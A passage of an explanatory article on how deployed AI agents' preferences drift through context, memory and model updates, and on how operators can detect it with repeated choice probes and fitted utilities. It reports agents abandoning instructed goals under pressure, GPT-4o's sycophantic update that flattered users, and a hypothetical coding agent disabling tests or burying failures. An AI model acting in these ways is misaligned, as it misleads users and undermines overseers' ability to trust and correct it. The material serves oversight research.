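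The team also had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had pursued one goal for a while and should have switched to another. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. When it lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In a transcript from a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its holdings prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

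Unclear instructions may explain part of this. The original firm wording told the agent to use its whole quarterly budget but was vague about existing holdings. When Menon and colleagues added a sentence that explicitly included them, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistent performance in the first takeover test. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. An agent that responds to vague instructions by keeping what it holds may mildly prefer to leave things alone, or it may have misunderstood the job, and the drift score is the same in both cases.

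These takeover results are less general than they may appear from the number of models tested. The first test used a single drifted transcript with ten random seeds per model, and most models varied a great deal between runs. The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while staff messages and reports of deaths pushed it to put the sickest first. The drift score was the number of patient pairs in the wrong order divided by the maximum possible. When models took over from a GPT-4o mini run under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. The team suspects that sorting a queue is easier than trading, which involves more tools and more possible actions. An agent can also cause harm without drifting in this test, since one with a perfect score of zero leaves critically ill uninsured patients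 waiting.

### What remains after someone restores the self-description

A transcript normally ends with its task, so an agent's preferences can drift over weeks only if something carries the changes from one session to the next. Tallam tested whether memory can preserve the effects of an edit to the agent's self-description after someone restores the original. The original description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the edited one called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. During a training phase under the edited description, the agent interacted with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in memory.

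GPT-4.1 mini then answered five ambiguous questions under four conditions. The questions were about risky business decisions, such as whether to deploy an urgent software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

| Condition | Self-description | Stored memory | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
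| Edit only | Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | From training phase | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | From training phase | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

After the original description was back, the score for decisive style was still 5.4. The share of the change that remained was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

An operator who read only the restored file would have expected careful answers. The agent did not give them, so the judge gave a low score for how well its answers matched the current description.

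In this very small experiment, one model answered five questions and another model from the same family was the only judge. If the judge had scored the reverted answers one point lower on average, the ratio would have been 0.48. The experiment also had no control in which the agent built up memory from the same users under its original description. Notes about users wanting quick, confident answers could make any agent more decisive, even if nobody had edited its self-description. The result therefore supports the claim that memory can keep behaviour changed after a visible fix, but it doesn't show that the edit shaped the memory, as the ratchet problem requires.

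Tallam's follow-up tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks, without a judge. It measured how far each answer's meaning had moved from the control answer, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar they are. The distance in the reverted condition was on average 78% of the distance with both edit and memory for GPT-4o mini, and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The memory consisted of 50 generic technical questions and answers unrelated to the edit. These may have changed the models' answers merely by being in the context, so the high percentages don't necessarily show strong persistence. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters in the control condition and 575 in the reverted one, which is consistent with the model imitating the short answers in its memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot separate the lasting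 effect of memory from a general sensitivity to extra text.

If memory does preserve such changes, it deserves more attention than the self-description file. Tallam proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

oversight burden = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the part changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour, r how easily someone can reverse a change and o how easily someone can observe it. With Tallam's illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02 and memory 0.61. The values are guesses, but the reasoning is sensible: the file changes more often, but a reviewer can compare versions and restore an old one, whereas the effects of memory are harder to see and to undo.

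### Where preferences stayed nearly the same

A long context doesn't always change an agent's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues inserted their choice questions into long software-engineering logs and fitted utilities to the answers at ten points as the log grew. For seven randomly chosen outcomes, GPT-4o mini's utilities stayed nearly flat, with trend-line slopes from −0.06 to 0.07. Across all outcomes, both GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o gave rankings inside the logs that correlated highly with their rankings when the questions were asked alone.

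The fitted utilities ranged from roughly −3 to 3. If the slopes are per checkpoint, the steepest would add up to a small but not negligible change of about 0.6 over the whole log. The bigger limitation is that the logs were unrelated to the questions. A bug report about a plotting library gives a model no reason to change how it weighs saving a child against saving an AI model's parameters from deletion. The test is good evidence that length alone has little effect on preferences, and it agrees with the filler experiment in the trading task.

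In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested something closer to persuasion. They built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey and paired them for nearly 4,000 debates on topics such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each debate, the software stored a summary that included any change of position and its estimated effect on the persona's values. Later debates started from these summaries, so small shifts could accumulate.

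Few personas drifted with any of the three models. On the strict measure, which also counts a move from a clear position to a balanced one, 1.9% drifted with GPT-4o, 3.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% with the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. On a lenient measure, the figures were 0.8%, 1.0% and 2.4%. However, the study compared each persona's first two debates with its whole history, which included those two and was only about six debates long on average, so averaging could hide a late change. A language model also judged the scores, and Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate.

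Despite the low drift, the population's values ended up far from the survey's. In the survey data, 10.3% of personas were in the group that combines traditional values with an emphasis on economic and physical security. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% there with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% with Gemma. The share with balanced positions on both survey dimensions fell from 19.8% to between 6.6% and 13.0%. Much of this distortion was there from the start. More than half the personas failed to express their assigned values in the first two debates, which served as the baseline for measuring drift. A monitor that compares an agent only with its own first week would likewise report stability for an agent that had never behaved as its operator intended.

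The results in Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) are much more pessimistic, but they come from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modelled the behaviour of agents built on GPT-4 and Claude models. In drifting systems, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and drift was detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures are projections that depend on the simulation's assumptions, and they don't measure how often deployed agents drift. Readers could mistake them for field measurements because the limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months. Rath's proposed stability index, which combines 12 measures such as tool choice and answer length, may still be useful as a list of things to log.

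### What separates settings that drift from those that don't

The content of an agent's context affects its preferences more than the length does. Utilities hardly changed when the context contained software logs unrelated to the choices, and filler text produced little drift in the trading task. The agents that drifted had read arguments for the other goal, or a record of choices that favoured it.

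A record of past choices can also keep an agent steady. If it begins by following its instructions and only has to continue, copying its own behaviour helps it resist pressure. This would explain why several newer models stayed on course for 30 quarters on their own but went wrong within ten quarters of inheriting a bad transcript. This copying becomes a problem when the goal changes, another agent made the earlier choices, or the right action is to undo something. The debates may have been stable for a similar reason, since each persona's memory contained positions it had already taken, but Atif and colleagues did not test this.

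Clear instructions protect an agent only as far as they cover the choice it faces. In the trading task they named the correct goal, so the agent could return to it even late in a bad transcript. The coding agent has no such instruction about checking. In January its record consists mostly of full checks, which should help keep it steady. A few weeks of trivial edits could fill its context or memory with quick checks, and it would have no instruction to return to full checks when harder edits arrived. Preferences could plausibly drift slowly this way, but these experiments don't test it. The trading runs that produced most of the evidence lasted at most 74 steps in a single session, and always had a right answer.

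## How training and silent updates change a model already in use

The agents in the trading runs drifted without any change to the underlying model, but a developer can also change the model itself while customers keep using it under the same name. It may fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples or feedback), rewrite its standing instructions, or put a different model behind the old name. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent a fixed set of questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly around October 2, when OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" from its May version to its August version. If an operator had built the coding agent on that name, the switch would have changed the agent even though the operator had not edited any code.

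### Small updates that pass their tests

Suppose the coding agent's decline from January to June came from five updates, each of which cut the utility gap by 0.2. Before each release, the developer runs the old and new versions on 200 test edits each and compares their shares of full checks. The share falls by 2.3 percentage points at the first update and by 3.7 at the last. Chance alone makes two such tests differ by three or four points, so none of the five updates looks unusual. These comparisons miss the decline because the baseline changes with every update. Together, the updates lower the share by 15 points, about four times the chance variation, and the developer would probably notice if it tested June's version against January's.

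The total reaches 1.0 only because all five updates change the gap in the same direction. If each one raised or lowered the gap by 0.2 at random, the typical total change after five would be about 0.45. Updates are more likely to change the gap in the same direction when the developer keeps training towards the same kind of feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that passed its tests but made a model behave worse involved sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT led the model to flatter people, and also to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

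OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, so the total has roughly the form

reward = a₁ · r₁ + a₂ · r₂ + …,

where each r is a signal and each a is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

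In an invented example, the main training signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings the rest, the frank answer's combined score is higher by 0.08. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer's is higher by 0.04. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

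Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to look for. None of OpenAI's required deployment evaluations measured sycophancy either. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model.

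The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and also do better in the trial.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

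In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to revise its training and standing instructions to discourage sycophancy. In its second account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment checks and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial looked good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases and promised to announce subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

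This case shows that several changes can each pass their tests and still shift the balance between honesty and agreeableness when a developer combines them. The shift was quick, so it is not evidence that preferences drift gradually in deployed models, or of how long a gradual drift would go unnoticed. It may have been discovered quickly because about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many could compare the new version with the one they had used days before. The same shift spread over five updates would have given them a much weaker contrast each time.

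OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before April. Neither account gives sycophancy scores for earlier versions, so an outsider can't tell whether sycophancy rose suddenly with the April update or had already been rising gradually.

### Which stage of training moves a model's stances

A developer can follow such changes during training by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, and asking each the same questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* with four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They chose 550 questions on 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two team members checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with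 92%.

Averaging over the answers gives a checkpoint's value on a topic, which consists of three probabilities, one for each stance s. The team then calculated

drift magnitude = v(s) at the end of a training stage − v(s) at its start,

drift time = steps until v(s) comes close to its highest or lowest point / all steps in the stage.

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval around that point. A magnitude of 0.38 for "neutral" with a drift time of 0.09 means that neutral answers became 38 percentage points more common and came close to their peak after 9% of the training.

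Those are the actual figures for the smaller Llama model on immigration during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. When the team fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the neutral share barely moved and support rose by 15 points. The stances in the training data explain this difference fairly well. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers normally use both collections to teach a model to follow instructions, not to change its views.

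The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO, on two standard datasets and concluded that this stage changes values little or not at all. That conclusion fits the results for abortion, where support rose by 5 to 11 points on one of the datasets, but it fits less well for climate change, where support rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO. Supervised fine-tuning still produced the largest and fastest changes.

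The team suspected that preference optimisation had little effect because the better and worse answers in the standard data mostly took the same stance and differed in style. To test this, they wrote a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers on immigration as better, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With a weaker penalty, the model drifted more.

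This result fits the GPT-4o episode. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they may create a consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, which the standard datasets lack. Developers can screen the data for such differences before training, for example by using directions inside the model that correspond to traits.

The study provides less evidence about routine updates. Its supervised fine-tuning began with models not yet trained as assistants, so the large early shifts include learning to answer questions at all. A deployed assistant has already had this training, so an update may change it less. The study's questions also measured stated views rather than choices.

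### Comparing versions from outside

Customers can't usually inspect checkpoints, but they can put the same questions to a service at different times. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The June version was skipping the reasoning, much as the coding agent skips its full check, except that here the user had explicitly asked for the reasoning.

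The study drew immediate objections because its first version tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported a further test with 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this reading, neither version could do the task, and only the default guess had changed.

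Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, and the figures of 84% and 51% come from this fuller test. The March version did well on these composites but worse on those the critics used, probably because the two groups chose their numbers differently. The critics used only products of two primes above 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, many of which are recognisable as composite by their last digit.

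The other main objection concerned code. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version added formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share that passed their tests had instead risen from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. An operator who tracked only the share that ran as delivered would have wrongly concluded that its programming had declined.

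The opinion survey in the same study comes closer to measuring preferences. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions in both March and June, and 27% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice, which gives an idea of how much of the change could be due to chance. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

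### Ordinary variation beside a real change

Repeating the questions every day gives a fuller picture than two snapshots. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) put the same items to five chatbot configurations twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, through their ordinary chat interfaces. These were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two settings of Claude Opus 5. The chatbots scored the long-term effect on the United States of 40 presidential actions (from −5 to +5) and 15 hypothetical reforms (from 1 to 5).

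Vasilyev measured drift as the average absolute difference between scores for the same item given d days apart:

D(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|.

For the presidential actions, the differences were as follows.

| Responses compared | Gemini and the three Claude configurations | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.55 |
| One day apart | 0.08 to 0.20 higher than on the same day | 0.67 |
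| 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | About 1.0 |

The chatbots gave different answers even when they received an identical prompt twice in a row. Their answers differed more between consecutive days than within a day, but this increase probably has little to do with time, because Vasilyev shuffled the items every day and used the same order for both runs within a day. For every configuration except Mistral's, answers given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers given one day apart. Most of what might look like a month's drift is therefore variation that was already there on the first two days.

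Mistral's difference grew by about 0.3, to about 1.0, because the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new system on September 27. The most visible sign was a renamed option in the interface. The average size of the scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence on a five-point scale fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Confidence was lower on every day after the switch than on any day before it. The switch also made the chatbot more consistent from run to run and brought its scores for presidential actions closer to those of the other chatbots, so the change was not obviously for the worse.

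Mistral's difference rises steadily with the number of days between responses. Slow drift would produce this curve, but a single sudden switch can too, because pairs of days further apart are more likely to span the switch. Only 1 in 29 pairs one day apart spans it, compared with half of the pairs ten days apart and all pairs at least 16 days apart. The daily averages show the switch immediately, so an operator should check them before concluding that a system is drifting.

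Vasilyev also found two temporary changes. On six days in September, Sonnet 5 gave the end of its training data as August 2026 instead of January. On those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested. On five days between September 15 and 21, Opus gave more hesitant ratings at both settings. The share of actions it scored as zero rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, from no more than 2.5% on other days. The episode ended when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Vasilyev could not determine the cause. Because he chose the five days after seeing the data, the episode may look more distinct than it was, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when he compared all days before the release with all days after it.

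An operator who recorded a baseline on September 18 would have measured Opus on one of its unusual days. The next month's test would have shown a large change, even though the model had only returned to normal. Testing on several days reduces this risk, and a formal test for a changed model can account for ordinary variation.

An operator of a coding agent would have to measure the ordinary variation in its checking separately.

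### Whether updates add up over months

A month is too short to show whether successive updates push a model in the same direction. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right over time, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing a slow change made up of small updates, although the total movement was small.

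Some shifts don't match any known update. Cen and colleagues found one on September 3, 2024, when the answers of several Claude and GPT models changed suddenly. Competing companies seldom change their models on the same day, so a shared cause, such as the software that sent the questions, seems worth ruling out. The change was also mild. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote both before and after it, in slightly different words. Cen and colleagues compared answers using embeddings, which are affected by wording as well as opinion.

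*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared xAI's Grok 3 in February with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations. The content of the answers differed considerably, but two measurements can't show whether the answers changed all at once or over several releases, or why they changed.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which calls for daily or weekly monitoring, points out that researchers usually can't fill such gaps later because they can't get the answers a chatbot would have given last month. Dated versions of a model help while the developer keeps them available, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them available for a few months. An operator who wants to compare a model's answers in June with those from January therefore has to save the January answers at the time.

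## Repeating choice tests and comparing the fitted utilities

Choices are the most useful answers to save. An operator writes a fixed set of outcomes, shows them to the system two at a time and records which one it picks. A program then estimates a utility for each outcome from these choices. The operator repeats the test every month and compares the new utilities with the baseline.

Mazeika and colleagues worked out most of this procedure, though they used it mainly to compare different models. Their outcomes are short sentences such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They labeled two outcomes A and B, asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the reply. They asked most questions ten times, because a model's answers may vary, and presented the outcomes in both orders. For the coding agent, one outcome might be "the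 full test suite runs and the user waits 30 minutes" and another "a short test runs at once."

These standard questions, or *probes*, have to go to the whole agent, including its standing instructions and memory. Testing a copy and deleting it afterwards is safer, because the answers could otherwise end up in the agent's memory, and the agent might copy them in its real work.

### The Thurstonian model

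The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the underlying model in 1927. It gives each outcome o a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The system chooses as if it drew one value from each of the two curves and took the outcome with the higher value. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the fraction is 1 / 1.41 = 0.71 and the probability is 76%. In log-odds, that is a utility gap of about 1.15.

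A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. To test the fit, researchers hold back some pairs and see whether the fitted utilities predict the choices made in them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) held back 5% of the pairs in each topic and also tested whether saving more members of a group had a higher utility than saving fewer. An operator could include similar pairs, such as the same check with a 10-minute wait or a 20-minute wait. If the agent began to choose the longer wait, it would probably be misreading the questions, and that month's other answers would be suspect too.

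Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fit a utility function better and that larger models' utilities resembled each other more. An operator who switches to a larger model should therefore expect some utilities to change even if nobody intended it. The models' political preferences were tightly clustered, and larger models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed.

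### Exchange rates

Utilities are hard to interpret by themselves, so the team converted some of them into exchange rates. For a good X that comes in quantities, such as lives saved, they fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a · ln N + b

and looked for the amounts of two goods that have the same utility. If goods X and Y have the same slope a, those amounts satisfy

N(Y) / N(X) = exp( [b(X) − b(Y)] / a ).

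The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model's answers to direct questions may contradict such rankings, so a questionnaire could miss them.

The exponential makes these exchange rates very sensitive to small differences in utility. With a slope of 0.4, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference of only 0.92 in utility, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. An error of 0.1 in one of the constants would change the rate by 28%. This may explain why Trhlik and colleagues found that the order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts while exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 1.55. At the same slope, a utility shift of 0.18 would change a rate by that factor.

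A more direct way to find an exchange rate is to vary one amount until the choice switches. To measure how models discount the future, Mazeika and colleagues had them choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the delayed amount that the model was as likely to choose as the $1,000. An operator could do the same with the coding agent by varying the extra wait for a full check from 5 to 60 minutes.

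### Why probes should sit near indifference

Violation counts reveal little about a large gap g because the probability p changes with g at a rate of only p(1 − p). The variance of a single yes-or-no outcome is also p(1 − p). The *Fisher information*, which measures how much one answer reveals about g, is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

I(g) = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p).

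With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

| Utility gap | Probability | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | about 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | about 950 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | about 5,700 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

An answer at an even choice carries roughly 5,500 times as much information as one at a gap of 10. An answer at a gap of 1 still carries almost 80% of the maximum, so a probe doesn't need to be exactly even.

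To learn about a forbidden act from such probes, the operator has to assume that the weight that shifts the evenly balanced choice also affects the forbidden one. Suppose a proper bug fix takes the coding agent 40 minutes longer than disabling the failing test but is otherwise worth 18 more. At January's cost weight of 0.10, the gap is 18 − 0.10 × 40 = 14, the starting value in the earlier table of expected violations. The probe offers a full check that takes 30 extra minutes but is otherwise worth 3.0 more, so its gap is 3.0 − 0.10 × 30 = 0.

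In February, the cost weight rises to 0.12. The probe's gap falls to −0.6, and the share of full checks drops from 50% to 35%. With 400 answers a month, chance would typically change that share by three or four points, so the operator would notice a 15-point drop. The forbidden act's gap falls from 14 to 13.2, which raises the expected number of violations from 0.008 a month to 0.019. The operator would almost certainly see no violations in either month, so the count would not reveal the change.

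This works because both choices depend on the cost of time. If only the agent's reluctance to disable tests weakened, the 18 would shrink and the probe would stay at 50%. The operator therefore needs a probe for each consideration that keeps the agent away from the forbidden act. To measure reluctance to hide a failure, the operator could have the agent choose between reporting a failed test in the first line of a summary and mentioning it near the end. But the agent may not treat the forbidden act as a trade-off at all, in which case such probes would reveal little about it.

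### Finding close pairs and estimating the error

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which pairs have similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs and fit the utility model. They then pick new pairs whose fitted utilities are similar and whose outcomes have had few comparisons, ask about those, and refit. For the same number of questions, this method predicted the models' choices better than random sampling did.

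Later studies changed the sampling and the way of estimating errors. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, needed only 12,500 comparisons for 500 items, about a tenth of all pairs. They read the model's probabilities for the two answers instead of sampling many replies. An operator who can do this has less need for close probes, because one query reveals the probability. However, many commercial services don't provide these probabilities, and if a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

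In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 teaching scenarios and asked GPT-5.1 to choose between the two scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, ten times per pair, five in each order. Only 0.22% of sampled triples were circular, and the fitted utilities predicted the preferred option in 92.79% of pairs. Many of the 102,960 calls probably involved easy choices, since a third of the scenarios deliberately contradicted a principle of good teaching. Easy choices also make circular preferences less likely.

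*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) provides the best evidence on how repeatable such a test is. Jee and Shaw asked eight models to choose between films from a set of 200, first covering all the films and then concentrating on pairs with similar scores and the top of the ranking. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which is another name for the logistic formula, and calculated standard errors from the Fisher information of the whole set of comparisons. This accounts for the correlation between errors in two films' scores when both have been compared with the same other films.

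Jee and Shaw ran the full test of 4,000 comparisons five times per model. The average rank correlation between runs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, so an operator who found a correlation of 0.85 between January and June could not conclude that anything had changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the least stable ranking, yet it gave the same answer every time when they repeated individual questions. Most of its instability must therefore have come from which pairs each run included and the order in which it showed them.

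It makes sense to search for close pairs once and then reuse the same pairs, orders and wording every month. The baseline should come from fresh answers collected after the operator selects the pairs, not from the answers used to select them. If the system has a 70% chance of choosing one option in a pair, ten answers will still split five to five about one time in ten. If the operator selects the pair because of that even split, it will probably look less even the next month, although the system's preferences haven't changed.

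*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) describes intervals for the fitted utilities based on either a normal approximation or the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data. Bootstrap intervals depend on what the operator resamples. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 1.35 million answers from ten models but resampled the dilemmas, of which the main analysis had only 18. More answers about the same dilemmas make the result more precise for those dilemmas, but they can't show that it holds for others. Similarly, thousands of answers to one probe could establish that the coding agent had changed its choice about one 30-minute wait, but the operator would need many different probes to conclude that it gives less weight to care in general.

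### Comparing two dates

Fitted utilities have no natural zero, because adding 5 to every utility leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predicted choices, unchanged. Researchers usually set the average to zero, as Jee and Shaw do, but this can mislead when there are few items. If one of three utilities falls by 1, it will appear after centring to have fallen by 0.67 and the other two to have risen by 0.33, though neither changed.

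The unit is arbitrary too, and Nutter and colleagues set every σ to 1. Greater randomness in the choices therefore shrinks every fitted gap by the same factor, as in the earlier example of erratic judgement, but the items keep their order.

An example with three items shows the difference between this and a changed preference. Suppose the coding agent's January utilities are 3 for a full check, 1 for a short test and 0 for no test. In the first scenario, its choices are twice as random by June. In the second, the only change is that the utility of the full check has fallen from 3 to 2. The last column gives the *decisiveness* that Nutter and colleagues use, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, which is 0 for pure chance and 1 for complete certainty.

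| | Full check over short test | Short test over none | Full check over none | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 88% (gap 2.0) | 73% (gap 1.0) | 95% (gap 3.0) | 0.71 |
| June, twice as random | 73% (gap 1.0) | 62% (gap 0.5) | 82% (gap 1.5) | 0.45 |
| June, full check worth less | 73% (gap 1.0) | 73% (gap 1.0) | 88% (gap 2.0) | 0.56 |

An operator who asked only about the choice between the full check and the short test would get 73% in both cases. The choice between the short test and no test distinguishes the cases, because it shifts only if the randomness has changed. Decisiveness alone can't distinguish them, because it falls in both.

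With more items, the operator can choose some as *anchors*, whose utilities should stay fixed relative to one another, and fit

June utility = k · January utility + c + δ.

Here k is the change of unit, c is the change of zero and δ is the change in one item's utility. Setting δ to zero for the anchors determines k and c. If the short test and no test are the anchors, the more random agent has k = 0.5 and c = 0, so δ for the full check is 1.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. For the other agent, k = 1 and δ = 2 − 3 = −1.

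Two anchors are too few in practice. If the utilities of the full check and the short test had fallen by 1.5 and 0.5, the result would look exactly like doubled randomness. With 20 anchors, separate changes are unlikely to shrink every gap by the same factor. Measurement error in the January utilities can also make an unchanged agent appear more random, because it pushes an ordinary regression estimate of k below 1. Fitting both months together avoids this.

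The anchors should not all be close choices. An even choice stays even however random the system becomes, so it gives no information about k. The information one answer gives about k is g² · p(1 − p), which peaks at a gap g of about 2.4, or a 92% preference. An operator therefore needs fairly lopsided pairs to measure randomness and nearly even ones to detect a changed preference, because extra randomness can't shift a nearly even choice far.

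Nutter and colleagues found that training can make a model's choices much more random. They trained models on invented documents to install hidden behaviours, such as a special concern for animal welfare, and then measured preferences among 500 general items. When they trained the finished assistant directly, average decisiveness fell from 0.65 to 0.33 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.85 to 0.42 for Llama-3.3-70B. When they trained the model's earlier, pre-assistant version and added the parameter changes to the assistant, decisiveness fell only to 0.45 and 0.73. An operator who compared raw utilities before and after such an update would see hundreds of apparent preference changes, many of which could be due to the shrinking scale of the utilities.

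Huang gets a unit from outside the choices. Models rated each course of action in a dilemma on numerical scales under 24 conditions, and the difference between the two courses' ratings gave a stance θ between −1 and 1. The fitted choice model was

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s)),

where m is the pull of the question's form, added or subtracted depending on the version, and s is the randomness. Without any such pull, a stance of 0.3 gives a probability of 82% when s is 0.2 and 68% when s is 0.4. An operator who repeated both the ratings and the choices could tell which of θ and s had moved, provided that the agent still used the rating scale in the same way. Precision is a problem, though. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 95% interval for s ran from 0.63 to 2.23 in one of Huang's fits, so even a doubling could have gone unnoticed.

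### Order effects and the form of the question

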